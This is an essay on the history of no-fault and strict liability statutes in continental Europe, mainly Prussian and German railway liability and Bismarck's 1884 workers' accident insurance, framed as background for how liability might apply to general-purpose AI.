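# No-fault liability statutes for hazardous technologies in continental Europe, and what they suggest for general-purpose AI

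## How liability without fault works and what a statute has to settle

A no-fault liability statute makes someone pay for accidents even if no one was careless. Legislatures in continental Europe have passed such statutes for particular technologies since 1838, when Prussia made railway companies liable for the damage their trains caused. Statutes on factory accidents, motor cars, aircraft, electricity, nuclear power, medicines and gene technology followed over the next century and a half. Some dangerous machines, such as steamships in Germany, never got one. This history can help us understand when legislatures give a new technology its own no-fault statute and whether general-purpose artificial intelligence calls for one.

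### Fault as the ordinary rule

Under fault liability, a person pays for harm only if they caused it intentionally or through lack of due care. The victim has to prove fault, damage and a causal link between them (Buiten, de Streel and Peitz 2022, *The Law and Economics of AI Liability*). If the victim can't prove fault, they bear the loss themselves. Wagner (2012), in *Strict Liability*, says the basic difference between fault and strict liability is who bears the loss when an accident happens despite due care. Under fault liability it is the victim, and under strict liability it is the person responsible for the danger.

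The continental civil codes based liability on fault. The French code of 1804, reproduced from the original edition in Criminocorpus' *Code civil* (2023), requires anyone whose fault causes damage to repair it (Article 1382), including damage caused by negligence or imprudence (Article 1383). Article 1384 adds responsibility for damage caused by people one answers for and by things in one's keeping. Much later, French courts interpreted the words about things in one's keeping as creating a broad liability without fault. The German Civil Code, in force from 1900, also rested on fault, with an exception only for harm done by animals.

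Jansen (2012) recounts in *Law of Torts/Delict, General and Lex Aquilia* that earlier civil lawyers could hold a defendant liable for the slightest fault, which let them shift accident losses even where nobody had done anything really wrong. By the early nineteenth century a narrower idea from natural law had prevailed, that fault meant moral blame for a forbidden act. Jansen argues that the law thereby lost its means of distributing accident risks sensibly, just as steam engines arrived.

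The drafters of the German Civil Code knew about railways but did not include them. According to *Risk and Strict Liability* (Brüggemeier, 2012), they did not want to overload the code with special provisions, and political attempts to write strict liability into it failed. Strict liability therefore developed outside the code, with a separate statute for each hazard. German courts have refused to extend these statutes by analogy, and the legislature has never adopted a general clause, a single provision imposing strict liability on all especially dangerous activities.

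Fault rules thus applied to any hazard that had no statute of its own. In a German case that the University of Texas School of Law publishes in translation, a storm tore an airship from its moorings and the anchor chain struck a spectator. The courts declined to apply the statutes on other dangerous things by analogy, considered his claim only under the code's fault provisions, and rejected it. Germany passed its aviation statute in 1922.

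In practice the line between fault liability and strict liability is less sharp than this suggests. Courts demand more care as the danger grows, so fault liability for a very dangerous machine can come close to strict liability. A legislature can also keep fault as the test but reverse the burden of proof, so that the defendant has to prove it was careful. The European directive of 1985 on defective products is usually described as strict, but it makes producers pay only where the product had a defect. Wagner argues that for faulty designs and missing warnings, the defect test amounts to asking what a diligent manufacturer would have done. A defendant that can show flawless care will usually avoid liability under these rules but would still have to pay under strict liability.

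### Two meanings of "no-fault"

The phrase "no-fault" covers two different institutions. Under strict liability, the victim still sues the person who runs the hazardous activity and must prove damage and causation, but not fault. The German name, *Gefährdungshaftung*, literally "liability for endangerment", reflects the basis of the claim: the defendant created or controlled a source of danger. A no-fault compensation scheme replaces the lawsuit with an insurance fund that pays victims by tariff, and nobody has to establish who was responsible. New Zealand has taken this furthest. It abolished the right to sue for personal injury in 1974 and put a general accident scheme in its place, as Shavell (2018) notes in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*.

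In the European cases, compensation schemes covered accidents at work. Germany introduced compulsory accident insurance in 1884, and Brüggemeier counts the French statute of 1898 as a later adoption of that model. The statutes on railways, motor cars, aircraft, electricity, nuclear power, medicines and gene technology instead impose strict liability.

Unlike strict liability, a fund can pay a victim who cannot identify a defendant. But strict liability gives each operator (the person who controls the hazardous thing and runs it for their own account) a reason to prevent accidents, because the operator must pay for the harm they cause. A fund gives a comparable reason only to the extent that the people who cause accidents also finance it, as German employers did.

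### Care and the level of activity

Lawyers usually defend strict liability by saying that whoever introduces a risk should guarantee others against it, can spread the losses and can reduce the danger. Economists make a narrower argument, which a small example illustrates.

Suppose an activity carried on without precautions has an expected harm of 100, where expected harm is the probability of an accident multiplied by its cost. A precaution costing 30 would cut the expected harm to 50. The precaution is worth taking because it saves more than it costs, and both rules lead the operator to take it. Under fault liability, the operator spends the 30 because a careful operator is not liable, while a careless one faces expected damages of 100. Under strict liability, the operator spends the 30 because doing so lowers its total expected cost from 100 to 80 (30 for the precaution and 50 in damages).

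The rules differ in who bears the remaining 50. Victims bear it under fault liability if the operator was careful, while the operator pays it under strict liability. Suppose the activity is worth only 40 to the operator. Under fault liability the operator goes ahead, because care costs only 30, and gains 10 while other people lose 50. Under strict liability the activity would cost the operator 80, so the operator drops it. An operator would go ahead with an activity worth 90 under either rule.

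Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, bases the general version of this argument on a distinction between care and level of activity. For a driver, care is how well they drive and level of activity is how many miles they drive. A court can judge whether someone drove too fast but has little basis for deciding how far they should have driven, so the standard of due care leaves out mileage and a careful driver has no legal reason to drive less. The same holds for anything else that courts leave out of the standard. Shavell's example is research into safety technology, in which a firm subject to fault liability will invest too little if courts don't consider it. When the operator sells a product or service, fault liability also affects demand through the price. Careful taxi firms, for example, charge fares that leave out the harm to pedestrians, so people take too many taxis.

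Strict liability leaves a similar problem on the victims' side. It normally comes with a defence that the victim was careless, so pedestrians still look before they cross, but a pedestrian who expects compensation has no financial reason to walk less. Shavell proved that no rule based on the parties' care and the victim's losses can get both activity levels right. The driver and the pedestrian would each have to bear the whole loss to choose the right amount of driving and walking, but any damages the driver pays reduce the pedestrian's loss. Strict liability is therefore better only where it matters more to restrain the people who create the danger than the people exposed to it.

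Shavell later argued that this is the usual situation, because people who risk death or injury have reasons to be careful that far outweigh any concern about damages. He offers this as an empirical intuition, which is plausible for bystanders but weaker where only property is at stake. He also ties the case for strict liability to danger that persists despite reasonable care. If due care removes nearly all the harm, the remaining 50 in the example shrinks towards zero and strict liability adds little.

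The argument has other limits. The 1980 model assumes that courts cost nothing and that nobody minds bearing risk, and it doesn't address who should fairly bear losses. The argument also holds only if the operator can pay the damages. Jansen doubts that liability prevents much harm where an insurer pays, and in personal injury cases an insurer or collective fund nearly always does.

The figure of 40 also counts only what the activity is worth *to the operator*. If the public gained another 60 that the operator could not charge for, the total benefit would be 100 against costs of 80, and strict liability would have stopped a worthwhile activity. The worry that strict liability discourages useful innovation is best justified in such cases, especially for technologies whose benefits spread well beyond the people who pay for them.

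### The choices in every statute

A legislature that accepts the case for strict liability still has to decide most of the details. Brüggemeier blames the lack of any coherent doctrine on how much the German statutes differ in these details. The examples below come from his account unless the table names another source.

| Choice | What the drafters have to decide | Answers that legislatures have given |
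|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Which event triggers liability | Germany's railway statute of 1871: death or injury in the operation of a railway. Its aviation statute of 1922: harm from an *accident* in operating an aircraft |
| Liable person | Who pays | The German motor car statute of 1909 put strict liability on the car's keeper; a driver who was not the keeper answered only for fault, which the law presumed |
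| Victims and losses | Who can claim, and for what | Prussia in 1838 covered persons and goods, the Empire in 1871 persons only. The 1909 statute left out the car's own passengers |
| Defences | What releases the liable person | Act of God or the victim's own fault in 1871; an unavoidable event in 1909; no listed defence in 1922 |
| Cap | Whether the law sets a maximum | None in 1871; ceilings from 1909 |
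| Compulsory cover | Whether the liable person must hold insurance or another guarantee | For aircraft, in the statute of 1922; for cars, only in 1939 |
| Exemptions | Which operators or uses escape | The German code's strict liability for animals spares working domestic animals, as against what Shavell calls "luxury animals" |
| Ordinary fault claims | Whether victims can still sue for carelessness | Many European regimes keep the fault claim for losses that strict liability does not cover, as Buiten and colleagues describe; New Zealand abolished it for personal injury |

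Small differences in how a statute words its defences can shift large losses between defendants and victims. Force majeure, a modern term close to "act of God", means an external, extraordinary event that no care could avert. The defence of unavoidable event is wider and applies whenever even the utmost care would not have prevented the accident. A child running in front of a carefully driven car may well be an unavoidable event, but it is hardly force majeure, because it is an ordinary hazard of traffic. A statute with the wider defence therefore leaves victims to bear the loss from some accidents that were nobody's fault.

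The entries also depend on each other. Strict liability favours victims, and Buiten and colleagues observe that legislatures generally offset this by limiting the kinds of loss or the amount that victims can recover. Victims can then get limited compensation without proving fault, but must prove fault to recover the rest, which is possible only if the statute preserves the fault claim. Caps also affect insurance. The 1909 ceilings were meant to keep premiums affordable, while a duty to insure protects victims when the defendant cannot pay. The statute must also settle whether operators may contract out of liability, since a railway or an employer could otherwise make every passenger or worker sign away their claims.

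A statute must address causation separately, because a victim who no longer has to prove fault still has to show that the hazard caused the harm. This is easy after a train crash but can be very hard with a medicine or a chemical. Some statutes therefore add a presumption of causation, which treats the hazardous activity as the cause unless the defendant shows otherwise.

### General-purpose AI and the choice of cases

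General-purpose AI means a model that can do many kinds of task and that other firms build into many products and agents (software that carries out a series of steps on a user's behalf). The large language models behind chatbots and coding tools are familiar examples. The developer trains and supplies the model, and the deployer uses it in a product, service or business. A bank that answers customers through a model is a deployer, and so is a developer that runs its own chatbot. The older statutes could usually make one operator liable, such as a railway company that ran the trains, took the fares and controlled the danger. With AI, these roles may fall to different firms, and Buiten and colleagues argue that as a system becomes more autonomous, more control moves from its owners and users to its producer.

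Continental Europe, and Germany in particular, offers the best record for comparison. Germany's civil code required fault and its courts would not extend the special statutes to new hazards, so the legislature had to decide whether to impose liability without fault for each one. The French record is harder to interpret because the courts could impose such liability themselves. In 1930 France's highest court confirmed liability without fault for harm caused by things, in a case where a delivery truck had struck a girl and nobody could show that the driver was negligent. Where France has no statute for a given machine, the reason may be only that this case law already covered it. The cases run from 1838 to 1990 and span transport, industrial work, energy, medicine and biotechnology, so no single industry's politics can explain them all.

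The statutes alone cannot explain why legislatures acted, because every technology that got one was dangerous, and so were some that did not. Jansen points out that coaches went on killing far more people than trains, yet Prussia legislated for trains in 1838. Switzerland and Russia placed steamships under strict liability and Germany did not, though ships' boilers were no safer in Germany.

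## Railways: Prussia in 1838 and the German Empire in 1871

Prussia's Railway Act of 3 November 1838 made railway companies liable without fault when Prussia had a single line open, from Berlin to Potsdam. Martín-Casals, in *Technological Change and the Development of Liability for Fault*, says the line opened four days before the Act, while Bracht (1998), in *Der Bau der ersten Eisenbahnen in Preußen*, says it opened in November. Either way, the drafters had almost no Prussian accidents to learn from, though steam trains had run in England since 1825 and between Nuremberg and Fürth, in Bavaria, since 1835.

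The liability rule, section 25, was one provision in an Act that set the terms on which the state licensed private railway companies. Bracht recounts that these companies built most of Prussia's lines until the 1870s and needed more land than any earlier project had. If owners refused to sell, the companies could have the land expropriated.

The Act attached duties to these privileges. Its § 14 gave neighbouring landowners protection against dangers and disadvantages in the use of their land, as Mittermaier noted in his late-1850s article *Ueber die Haftungspflicht der Eisenbahnen*. Its § 23 allowed the authorities to issue safety rules. Under that power, the Regierung zu Düsseldorf issued its *Bahn-Polizei-Reglement* of 1841, which required the Düsseldorf–Elberfeld company to keep its track safe and did not change the company's liability for damage. Strict liability therefore applied in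 addition to safety regulation.

### The terms of § 25

§ 25 made the company liable for all damage to passengers and freight during transport, and for damage to "other persons and their goods". Brüggemeier says it remained unclear who these other persons were. People hit at a level crossing were the obvious case, but a farmer whose crops caught fire from a passing engine was a harder one, because the train had run normally.

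The company could avoid liability only by proving one of two defences. The first was that the injured person was at fault, and even slight carelessness by the victim defeated the whole claim.

The other defence was an unavoidable external event. Frantz's 1873 commentary, *Die Haftpflicht der Eisenbahn-, Bergbau- und Fabrik-Unternehmer*, reprints a speech in which a government commissioner explained the defence's origin to the Reichstag, the German parliament, in 1871. The State Council had borrowed it, while working on the 1838 bill, from a rule on ships' masters in the Prussian General Code of 1794. Under that rule, a master had to pay for damaged cargo unless he proved that the goods had spoiled from within or that an external accident he could not avert had damaged them. Because § 25 required the event to be external, a burst boiler or a broken axle, which comes from inside the railway,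 could not release the company even if nobody could have prevented it.

A final sentence added that the dangerous nature of the railway was not itself such an event. Without it, a company could have argued that some deaths are unavoidable because trains are heavy and fast. Brüggemeier sees this sentence as a step towards modern strict liability. The courts also applied § 25 to horse-drawn vehicles, so the danger in question was not peculiar to steam.

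### Innkeepers, carriers and landowners

The Prussian minister in charge had first planned a milder rule, which would have presumed the company at fault but let it escape liability by proving it had been careful. The final rule owed much to a written opinion the State Council requested from Friedrich Carl von Savigny, the most eminent German scholar of Roman law. Martín-Casals notes the irony that Savigny's academic work had shown little interest in liability without fault.

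Savigny gave separate arguments for two groups of victims. For passengers and freight, he used a Roman rule that made sea carriers, innkeepers and stable keepers liable without fault for the goods customers brought to them, except after an act of God. A railway could be treated as a new kind of carrier or innkeeper. This argument depends on a customer relationship, so it does not cover a farmer beside the track.

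On damage to landowners, Savigny argued that sparks often escape through nobody's fault and that nobody can prevent the damage. Making the owner bear it, he argued, would amount to expropriation without compensation for the company's benefit. He regarded strict liability as a fair return for the state's help in obtaining the companies' land by expropriation. Prussian law already contained a similar idea. Ehlers (2014), in *Die Entwicklung der öffentlich-rechtlichen Gefährdungshaftung in Deutschland*, quotes two provisions of the 1794 code under which individual rights gave way to the common good, but the state had to compensate anyone it forced to make such a sacrifice. Savigny placed the corresponding duty on the company that profited.

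He also had to explain why factories and steamboats, which used similar machines, should stay under fault liability. He argued that railway tracks cover vast distances, so preventive measures could not control the danger, and that people living near the line were exposed to it. The argument is fairly convincing for sparks but less so for collisions, which signals and timetables can prevent. Steamboats also travel long distances past other people's property.

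The economic study *The evolution of the German tort law in the 19th century* calls the 1838 rule a complete break with earlier law. This is true when a train sets a field on fire, since earlier law would not ordinarily have made anyone liable to a stranger for an accidental fire. But it overstates the change for passengers and freight, where the drafters adapted rules that lawyers had long applied to ships and inns.

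Some historians see a simpler motive. Prussia was still mainly agricultural, and John Kleeberg, whom Martín-Casals quotes, calls the Act "a law designed to benefit the landowning Junkers", the Prussian landed nobility. Brüggemeier agrees that Savigny's proposal to cover sparks and vibrations served the gentry's interests.

The text of § 25 fits this explanation only in part. It begins with passengers and freight, whose protection Brüggemeier considers its primary goal, and neighbours already had some protection under § 14. Landowners also gained less in court than the explanation would suggest. Judges rejected claims from owners whose land the state had expropriated for the line or who had a contract with the railway, and Mittermaier reports that Prussian owners got nothing for ash and dust. These later decisions are, however, weak evidence of what the drafters wanted in 1838.

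Landowners elsewhere often won compensation without any such statute. The Munich appeal court held in 1861 that running a locomotive was necessarily a culpable act, which effectively abandoned the fault rule while nominally keeping it. Another German decision, in 1859, treated the owner of burnt land like someone whose land had been expropriated, even though the railway had used the best available spark protection. The Florence court of appeal reasoned similarly in 1877, holding that a railway's licence did not include a right to set neighbouring property on fire. Courts in several countries thus protected property against railways, including in places where the Junkers had no influence. These decisions all came after 1838, so Prussian landowners could not have relied on them at the time.

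The landowner explanation therefore accounts for one part of § 25, the extension to outsiders' property. The carrier and innkeeper model better explains the protection of passengers and freight and the form of the liability.

### Contracting out and the railway workers

A serious weakness of § 25 was that it did not stop companies from excluding their liability by contract, and they regularly did so with passengers. For freight, according to an article printed next to Mittermaier's, German courts enforced such clauses unless the company had acted intentionally or with gross negligence. Mittermaier contrasted this field of law with American practice. New York courts did not let a railway free itself from liability by its own declaration, because that would leave the public at the companies' mercy.

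The drafters had barely considered railway workers, and then only as people whose mistakes the company would have to answer for. The courts nevertheless allowed workers injured during transport to claim under § 25, a right the legislature had not intended to give them. Companies responded by writing waivers into employment contracts, so workers often had to give up this right to get the job.

Legislatures closed these gaps in stages. The General German Commercial Code of 1861 made the liability binding in contracts of carriage, and on 3 May 1869 Prussia banned waivers for everyone else, including railway workers. Brüggemeier believes the Austrian railway liability Act of 5 March 1869 inspired the Prussian ban. The Austrian Act covered death and bodily injury, declared the company's fault "always presumed" and did not allow the parties to contract out. A Swiss Act of 1 July 1875 also covered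 inland shipping and funiculars.

Prussian workers therefore waited three decades for a protection that their employers could not remove by contract. When a statute lets parties waive strict liability by contract, people with little bargaining power get the least protection from it.

### The Imperial Liability Act of 1871

By the late 1860s workers were asking for stricter liability. The index to the parliamentary record, in the Bayerische Staatsbibliothek's *Haftpflicht*, lists a petition from 1868 about compensation for accidents that were not the victim's fault. In 1869 about 300 workers on four railways petitioned for stricter liability and company contributions to their sickness fund. The Reichstag referred both petitions to the government for consideration. The government's bill for the new German Empire had its first reading on 13 April 1871 and passed its final vote on 12 May.

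Under § 1 of the resulting Act, a railway company was liable if a person was killed or injured "in the operation of a railway", unless it proved that an act of God or the victim's own fault had caused the accident. Under § 2, the operator of a factory or mine was liable only if a manager or other representative was at fault.

The words "in the operation" moved the law away from its origins in contracts of carriage. Liability now depended on an accident in running the railway, and Frantz explains that passengers, staff and complete outsiders all had the same claim. Whoever ran the line as a business was liable, so a company that leased a railway from its owner was liable in the owner's place. The operator could still try to recover the money from the person whose fault had caused the accident. Victims had to show that the operation of the railway had caused their injury, which Frantz thought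 would require proof mainly where the death or injury did not follow immediately.

The Act covered only injury and death. The official reasons for the bill (the *Motive*) do not explain why it left out property. Brüggemeier suggests that the main aim was to compensate people hurt in industrial accidents, and freight owners could rely on their contracts. Landowners in Prussia lost nothing, because § 25 continued to apply to property there until a national statute replaced it in 1940. This is another difficulty for an account of German railway liability that centres on landowners, because the rule that spread to the whole Empire did not cover damage to their fields.

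The Act set no cap, which was normal at the time, and ruled out waivers. It did not mention compensation for pain and suffering, although Austria's Act included it. Frantz reports that the *Motive* stated a general principle that victims should be made whole but not enriched. It was less clear whether victims could recover lost profits. Frantz, relying on a Prussian judgment of 1854, thought they could not, whereas Brüggemeier says they could under the new Act.

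Much of the Reichstag debate that Frantz reprints concerned the defence of *höhere Gewalt* ("higher power"), the German term for force majeure. The government's commissioner said that it meant the same as the unavoidable external event in § 25, and cited an 1863 judgment of Prussia's highest court that had equated the two. The governments preferred the new term because the Commercial Code already used it and because they thought an imperial statute should not return to the vocabulary of a single state. The commissioner admitted that jurists had disputed the term's meaning and that he knew many definitions but none that covered everything. He thought its meaning could be worked out only from individual cases.

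This left much for the courts to decide. Frantz expected official railway regulations to play the largest part in deciding whether the defence applied. If an embankment caused a flood, the company could call the flood force majeure if the embankment complied with the regulations, but not if it broke them. On this reading a company's care still mattered, because following the rules could allow it to use the defence. To keep rulings consistent, the Reichstag adopted a motion by the deputy Eduard Lasker that gave the final appeal to the supreme commercial court, which already interpreted the same term in the Commercial Code.

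The *Motive* also show that the legislature had not settled on a theory. They refer to presumed fault, though the Act does not use the phrase. Proof of care could not rebut this presumption, so Brüggemeier describes both German railway rules as an *irrebuttable* presumption of fault. For the victim this is the same as strict liability, and only the justification differs. According to Brüggemeier, the idea of liability simply for creating a technical danger was unknown to German lawyers for most of the nineteenth century. The rule was in force for decades before anyone worked out the principle behind it.

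### Did strict liability slow the railways down?

Prussia is a good place to test the worry that strict liability stifles a new industry, because its railways were subject to strict liability almost from the start.

Martín-Casals reports that the Prussian network grew from no track in 1835 to almost 27,000 km in 1879, out of almost 43,000 km in Germany. He describes French growth as much slower, from 3,546 km in 1852 to 17,440 km in 1870. Italy had 7,780 km by 1876, and Spain had around 9,000 km by the middle of the 1880s. Brüggemeier concludes that the 1838 rule did not hinder the rapid expansion of the Prussian railways.

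Prussia added an average of about 660 km of railway a year between 1838 and 1879, compared with about 530 km a year in France between 1837 and 1870. These figures overstate Prussia's lead because the Prussian one extends nine years later and includes the lines of Hanover and other territories that Prussia annexed in 1866.

These countries also differed in many ways besides liability. Prussia gave its private railway companies financial support and began building lines at its own expense in the late 1840s. French courts made railways pay for burnt crops even when the company had taken every possible precaution, so France is not a clean example of the fault rule protecting the industry. England is a closer example, since its courts leaned towards negligence and its network also grew fast.

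The biggest problem with the test is that, in the industry's earliest years, a Prussian railway could avoid much of its liability to passengers and workers through a contract clause. The early growth figures therefore come from an industry under weaker strict liability than the text of § 25 suggests. The liability became fully binding only in 1869, when the railways were already an established business.

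The Prussian record is good evidence that a new industry can grow fast under strict liability. The liability may still have prevented some marginal lines from being built, and totals for the whole network would not reveal this. Any such effect would probably be small if railways were worth far more to their operators than the accidents cost.

### What counts as a railway

A statute for one technology has to identify that technology, but the 1871 Act left "railway" undefined. The Imperial Court, Germany's highest civil court, defined the term in a judgment that *Privatrechtsgeschichte des 19. Jahrhunderts* (Pfeifer 2019) reprints under the date 17 March 1879. The definition, a single sentence of more than a hundred words in the original, became famous for its length.

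The court began with the ordinary meaning of *Eisenbahn*, an iron track for moving things, and then asked what made such a track both useful and dangerous. Its answer was that hard, smooth metal reduces friction and so allows great weights to move at considerable speed. From this it built up the elements of a railway:

- an undertaking that repeatedly moves people or things over distances that are not wholly insignificant;
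- a metal track whose strength, construction and smoothness make it possible to carry heavy loads or reach a fairly high speed;
- a force that drives the movement, such as steam, electricity, animal or human muscle, or simply the weight of the wagons on a slope;
- a resulting effect that is relatively powerful and can destroy life or injure health.

The court's method was sensible, though its definition is easy to mock. It tied liability to the physical source of the danger rather than to the steam locomotive, the machine everyone had in mind in 1838. As a result, the Act could cover electric trains without an amendment. It could also cover a horse-drawn line, or wagons that workers pushed by hand along a works track, if the loads were heavy enough.

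The same method produced odd boundaries. A steam engine pulling a heavy load on an ordinary road fell outside the definition because it had no metal track, though it might well have been more dangerous to passers-by than a horse tram. Terms such as "not wholly insignificant" and "relatively powerful" also left judges to decide where the statute stopped. A worker hit by a wagon could claim without proving fault if the line was a railway, but if it was part of a factory, he had to prove that a manager or other representative of the firm was at fault.

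New kinds of railway repeatedly raised the question of what the liability statutes covered. In Switzerland, the Bundesgericht's *Politische Gemeinde St. Gallen gegen Brühlmann und Konsorten* of 1898 concerned the application of the railway liability Act to street tramways, after a cantonal court had upheld a claim for about 5,300 francs against the municipality. A later Act (Bundesversammlung, 1905) extended liability to railway construction and to auxiliary work that shared the special danger of running railways.

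German legislators themselves eventually revised the list of covered machines. A postwar bill, the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung schadensersatzrechtlicher Vorschriften*, replaced the word "railway" in § 1 with "rail or suspension railway" and added liability for property damage. It also gave lines running along public streets a separate defence, because trams, unlike trains on their own embankments, share the road with motor cars.

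## Accidents at work: Germany in 1884 and France in 1898

The Act of 1871 made railways strictly liable, but much of the most dangerous work in Germany was in mines and factories. *Incentives that Saved Lives* (Guinnane and Streb, 2012) describes several mining disasters just before the Act. A shaft collapse at a Saxon coal mine killed 101 people in 1867, and gas explosions in 1869 killed 99 miners in the Ruhr and 340 in Saxony. Miners at least belonged to mutual funds, the *Knappschaften*, which paid for treatment and for pensions that contemporaries thought too low. Other industries had nothing similar. Many injured workers and bereaved families ended up on poor relief, and local taxpayers complained that they were paying for the factories' accidents.

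### Fault liability for mines and factories

Reformers wanted to extend the railway rule to other dangerous industries, but heavy industry resisted and the attempt failed, as Brüggemeier recounts. § 2 of the 1871 Act instead made the operator of a mine, quarry, pit or factory liable when a manager, supervisor or other representative culpably caused a death or injury. This was stricter than the ordinary law because the firm had to answer for its managers' mistakes, but it did not cover the mistakes of ordinary workers and, above all, the injured worker had to prove the fault. The French code, then in force on the left bank of the Rhine, made employers responsible for ordinary workers' mistakes too, but Fuchs (2017), in *Ein sozialrechtlicher Quantensprung*, says that this broader rule never found acceptance in the rest of Germany.

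The *Motive*, as Frantz reprints them, explain why mines should not be treated like railways. Given the technology of the day, careful operation could usually prevent serious railway accidents, whereas mining accidents often came from natural forces that even the most careful operator could not control. A mine owner also had too many men to supervise. Every miner started work knowing that a colleague could kill many others by opening a safety lamp at the wrong moment, so it would be unfair to make the owner pay for such an accident.

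These reasons are hard to reconcile with Savigny's defence of strict liability for railways, which was that preventive measures could not control the danger. By 1871 the government was using uncontrollable danger as a reason against strict liability in mines. Savigny's reasoning is closer to Shavell's economic argument.

The *Motive* were more sympathetic to factory workers. They rejected the claim that wages already included a premium for danger, and accepted that a factory worker had to trust the employer's equipment. But they applied the same limits as in mining and did not change the burden of proof.

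### Why both sides came to dislike § 2

A worker who had lost an arm in a machine had to show which manager had done what wrong, and usually had no money for a long lawsuit. In 1877 the provincial government in Düsseldorf reported that the burden of proof made the law "illusory in most cases". Guinnane and Streb quote its account, in which victims usually received a meagre settlement or nothing. Many employers bought liability insurance, but this didn't necessarily help the victims, because insurers were better than employers at delaying claims. Fuchs notes that insurers generally paid only after losing in court.

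Employers also complained that judges were too ready to find for injured workers and too generous with damages. Louis Baare, who ran a large mining and steel company in Bochum, said that a worker who won his case became a pensioner and one who lost became a beggar. He thought this encouraged victims to gamble on a lawsuit.

One way to fix the law was to keep liability and make it stricter. In 1878, according to the index to the parliamentary record (the Reichstagsprotokolle), the deputy Hirsch introduced a motion asking the government to extend § 2 to all especially dangerous trades and to change the burden of proof. The Reichstag debated it for two days and sent it to committee, where it lapsed. In early 1880 the Imperial Office of the Interior drafted its own revision of the liability law.

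The chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, stopped this work. He turned to the industrialists' association, and Baare supplied a memorandum proposing accident insurance instead. In August 1880 Bismarck instructed his officials to base a bill on it. According to Fuchs, he told them to replace liability with insurance, limit the amount of compensation but pay it in more cases, and set up an imperial or state insurer. Heavy industry had defeated strict liability for its own accidents in 1871, and less than a decade later one of its leaders helped design a scheme that paid without fault. The limit on compensation largely explains the change.

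Bismarck also wanted to win workers away from the Social Democrats, whose party he had banned in 1878. He told parliament in March 1884 that it would be unjust to stop workers from defending themselves while refusing to help them (*Bismarck’s Reichstag Speech on the Law for Workers’ Compensation*). He argued that the state had a duty to look after injured workers and should not leave this duty to private companies that charged whatever the market would bear. He also objected that private insurance cost too much and made exports less competitive.

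Liberals preferred a wider liability act with private insurers, a position that Grenzboten's *Der neue Unfallversicherungsentwurf* was still attacking in 1884. They had some success. Bismarck failed to get his imperial insurance institution or a state contribution, and the law passed only at the third attempt. He had kept the final bill narrow because a wider one would have affected more interests and been harder to pass.

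### How the German scheme worked

The Accident Insurance Act of 6 July 1884 covered workers in mines, saltworks, quarries, shipyards, factories, steelworks and some dangerous building trades. It also covered salaried staff in these businesses who earned no more than 2,000 marks a year. The list came largely from § 2 of the 1871 Act, but added other businesses that used engines and firms that made explosives. The scheme's scope therefore still reflected its origins in liability for special danger.

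An accident in the course of the firm's operations was enough for a claim, even if the employer was not at fault or the worker had been careless. Fuchs says such carelessness had been the most common reason workers got nothing under the old law. In this respect the scheme was more generous than the strict liability of the railways, which a company could avoid by proving that the victim was at fault.

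For the first thirteen weeks, the worker's health insurance fund paid for treatment and support. After that, the accident scheme took over the medical costs and paid a pension for as long as the disability lasted. A worker who could no longer work at all received two thirds of his previous earnings, and a partly disabled worker received a corresponding fraction of that pension. If he died, his widow received 20 per cent of his earnings until she remarried, and each child received 15 per cent until the age of fifteen. Payments to the widow and children together could not exceed 60 per cent. If the worker had earned 900 marks a year, a widow with three children would have received 540 marks a year instead of 585 because of this cap.

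Employers alone financed the scheme. Every covered firm had to join a *Berufsgenossenschaft*, a mutual insurance association for its industry, which collected contributions and paid the benefits. Some associations, such as the one for makers of musical instruments, covered the whole country, while iron and steel had eight regional ones. Member firms governed the associations, and their votes depended on their size. A firm with 20 workers had one vote, and a firm with 10,000 had 108. The Imperial Insurance Office supervised the associations.

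Workers had a say only in disputes. Under the rules printed in Bödiker's *Die Gewerbe- und Versicherungsgesetzgebung des Deutschen Reichs*, a public official chaired each arbitration panel, which had two members elected by the association and two elected by the workers' representatives. The government had also planned standing workers' committees, but the Reichstag majority rejected them because it feared they would sharpen class conflict. According to the union chronology's entry *Unfallversicherungsgesetz vom 6. Juli 1884*, the Social Democrats voted against the Act because it did not cover all workers.

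In return for these benefits, workers and their families lost the right to sue the employer for damages, unless a criminal court had found that the employer caused the accident intentionally (§ 95). Under § 96, the association could still recover what it had paid from an employer who had caused the accident intentionally or by neglecting the special care that his trade required. Gross carelessness could therefore still cost a firm money, which went to the other employers in the association.

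The exchange seems to have made accidents cheaper for employers. Guinnane and Streb cite a contemporary calculation that one association spent about 182 marks per accident in 1886, while a private insurer had paid more than 500 in 1882. The comparison is rough because it covers only one association and one insurer. The total burden was also modest, with the average association collecting about 1.6 per cent of its members' wage bill for most of the period before 1914.

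The legislature extended Bismarck's initially narrow scheme to transport businesses in 1885, farming and forestry in 1886, and the rest of construction and seafaring in 1887. The number of insured industrial workers rose from almost three million in 1885 to 9.2 million in 1914. The scheme covered occupational diseases only from 1925, and later also covered journeys to work and accidents at school.

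### Pooled premiums and the incentive to be safe

The scheme was also meant to reduce accidents, and the way the associations divided their costs worked against this. Each association sorted its members' plants into risk classes and gave every class a risk figure based on past accidents. It then multiplied each plant's wage bill by the figure for its class to get a number of contribution units. A firm paid the same share of the association's yearly costs as it had of the total units:

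contribution of the firm = total costs × (firm's wages × risk figure) ÷ (sum of wages × risk figure for all firms)

If an association has 1,000 units and spends 50,000 marks, a firm with 100 units pays 5,000 marks, whatever its own accidents cost. Suppose this firm could spend 300 marks on a guard that would prevent accidents costing the association 1,000 marks. The guard is worth buying for the association as a whole, but the firm's contribution would fall by only 100 marks, because the other members would get 90 per cent of the saving. Most firms had a much smaller share, so they had even less reason to spend money on safety.

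Guinnane and Streb make the same point with a formal model. A firm that bears all its own accident costs will spend up to one mark to prevent one mark of expected costs. If the premium depends on the average of *n* similar firms, it will spend only up to 1/*n* of a mark. With fifty firms in a class, that is two pfennigs. If the premium is fixed, the firm will spend nothing to lower it.

They model the period between 1871 and 1884 as one of strict liability, and so conclude that the insurance scheme weakened incentives. That is correct if the scheme is compared with true strict liability, but it overstates what changed in 1884. Until then, workers outside the railways had to prove fault and seldom could, so most factory owners had never borne the full cost of their accidents.

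Other features of the tariffs also weakened the incentive to prevent accidents. An association normally kept a tariff for three to five years, so any reward for safety came late. The Imperial Insurance Office insisted on using accident data from the association's entire history because it believed more data gave better estimates. As a result, firms with new machinery kept paying for accidents caused by the old machinery. Contributions also depended on wages, so a firm could reduce them most quickly by employing fewer people.

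The early risk classes were also very broad. In the late 1880s a typical association had six or seven of them. In 1897 the association for smelting and rolling mills in the Rhineland and Westphalia gave the same risk figure, 35, to firms that smelted metals other than iron and to firms that drilled gun barrels. Its own statistics implied figures of 25 and 56.

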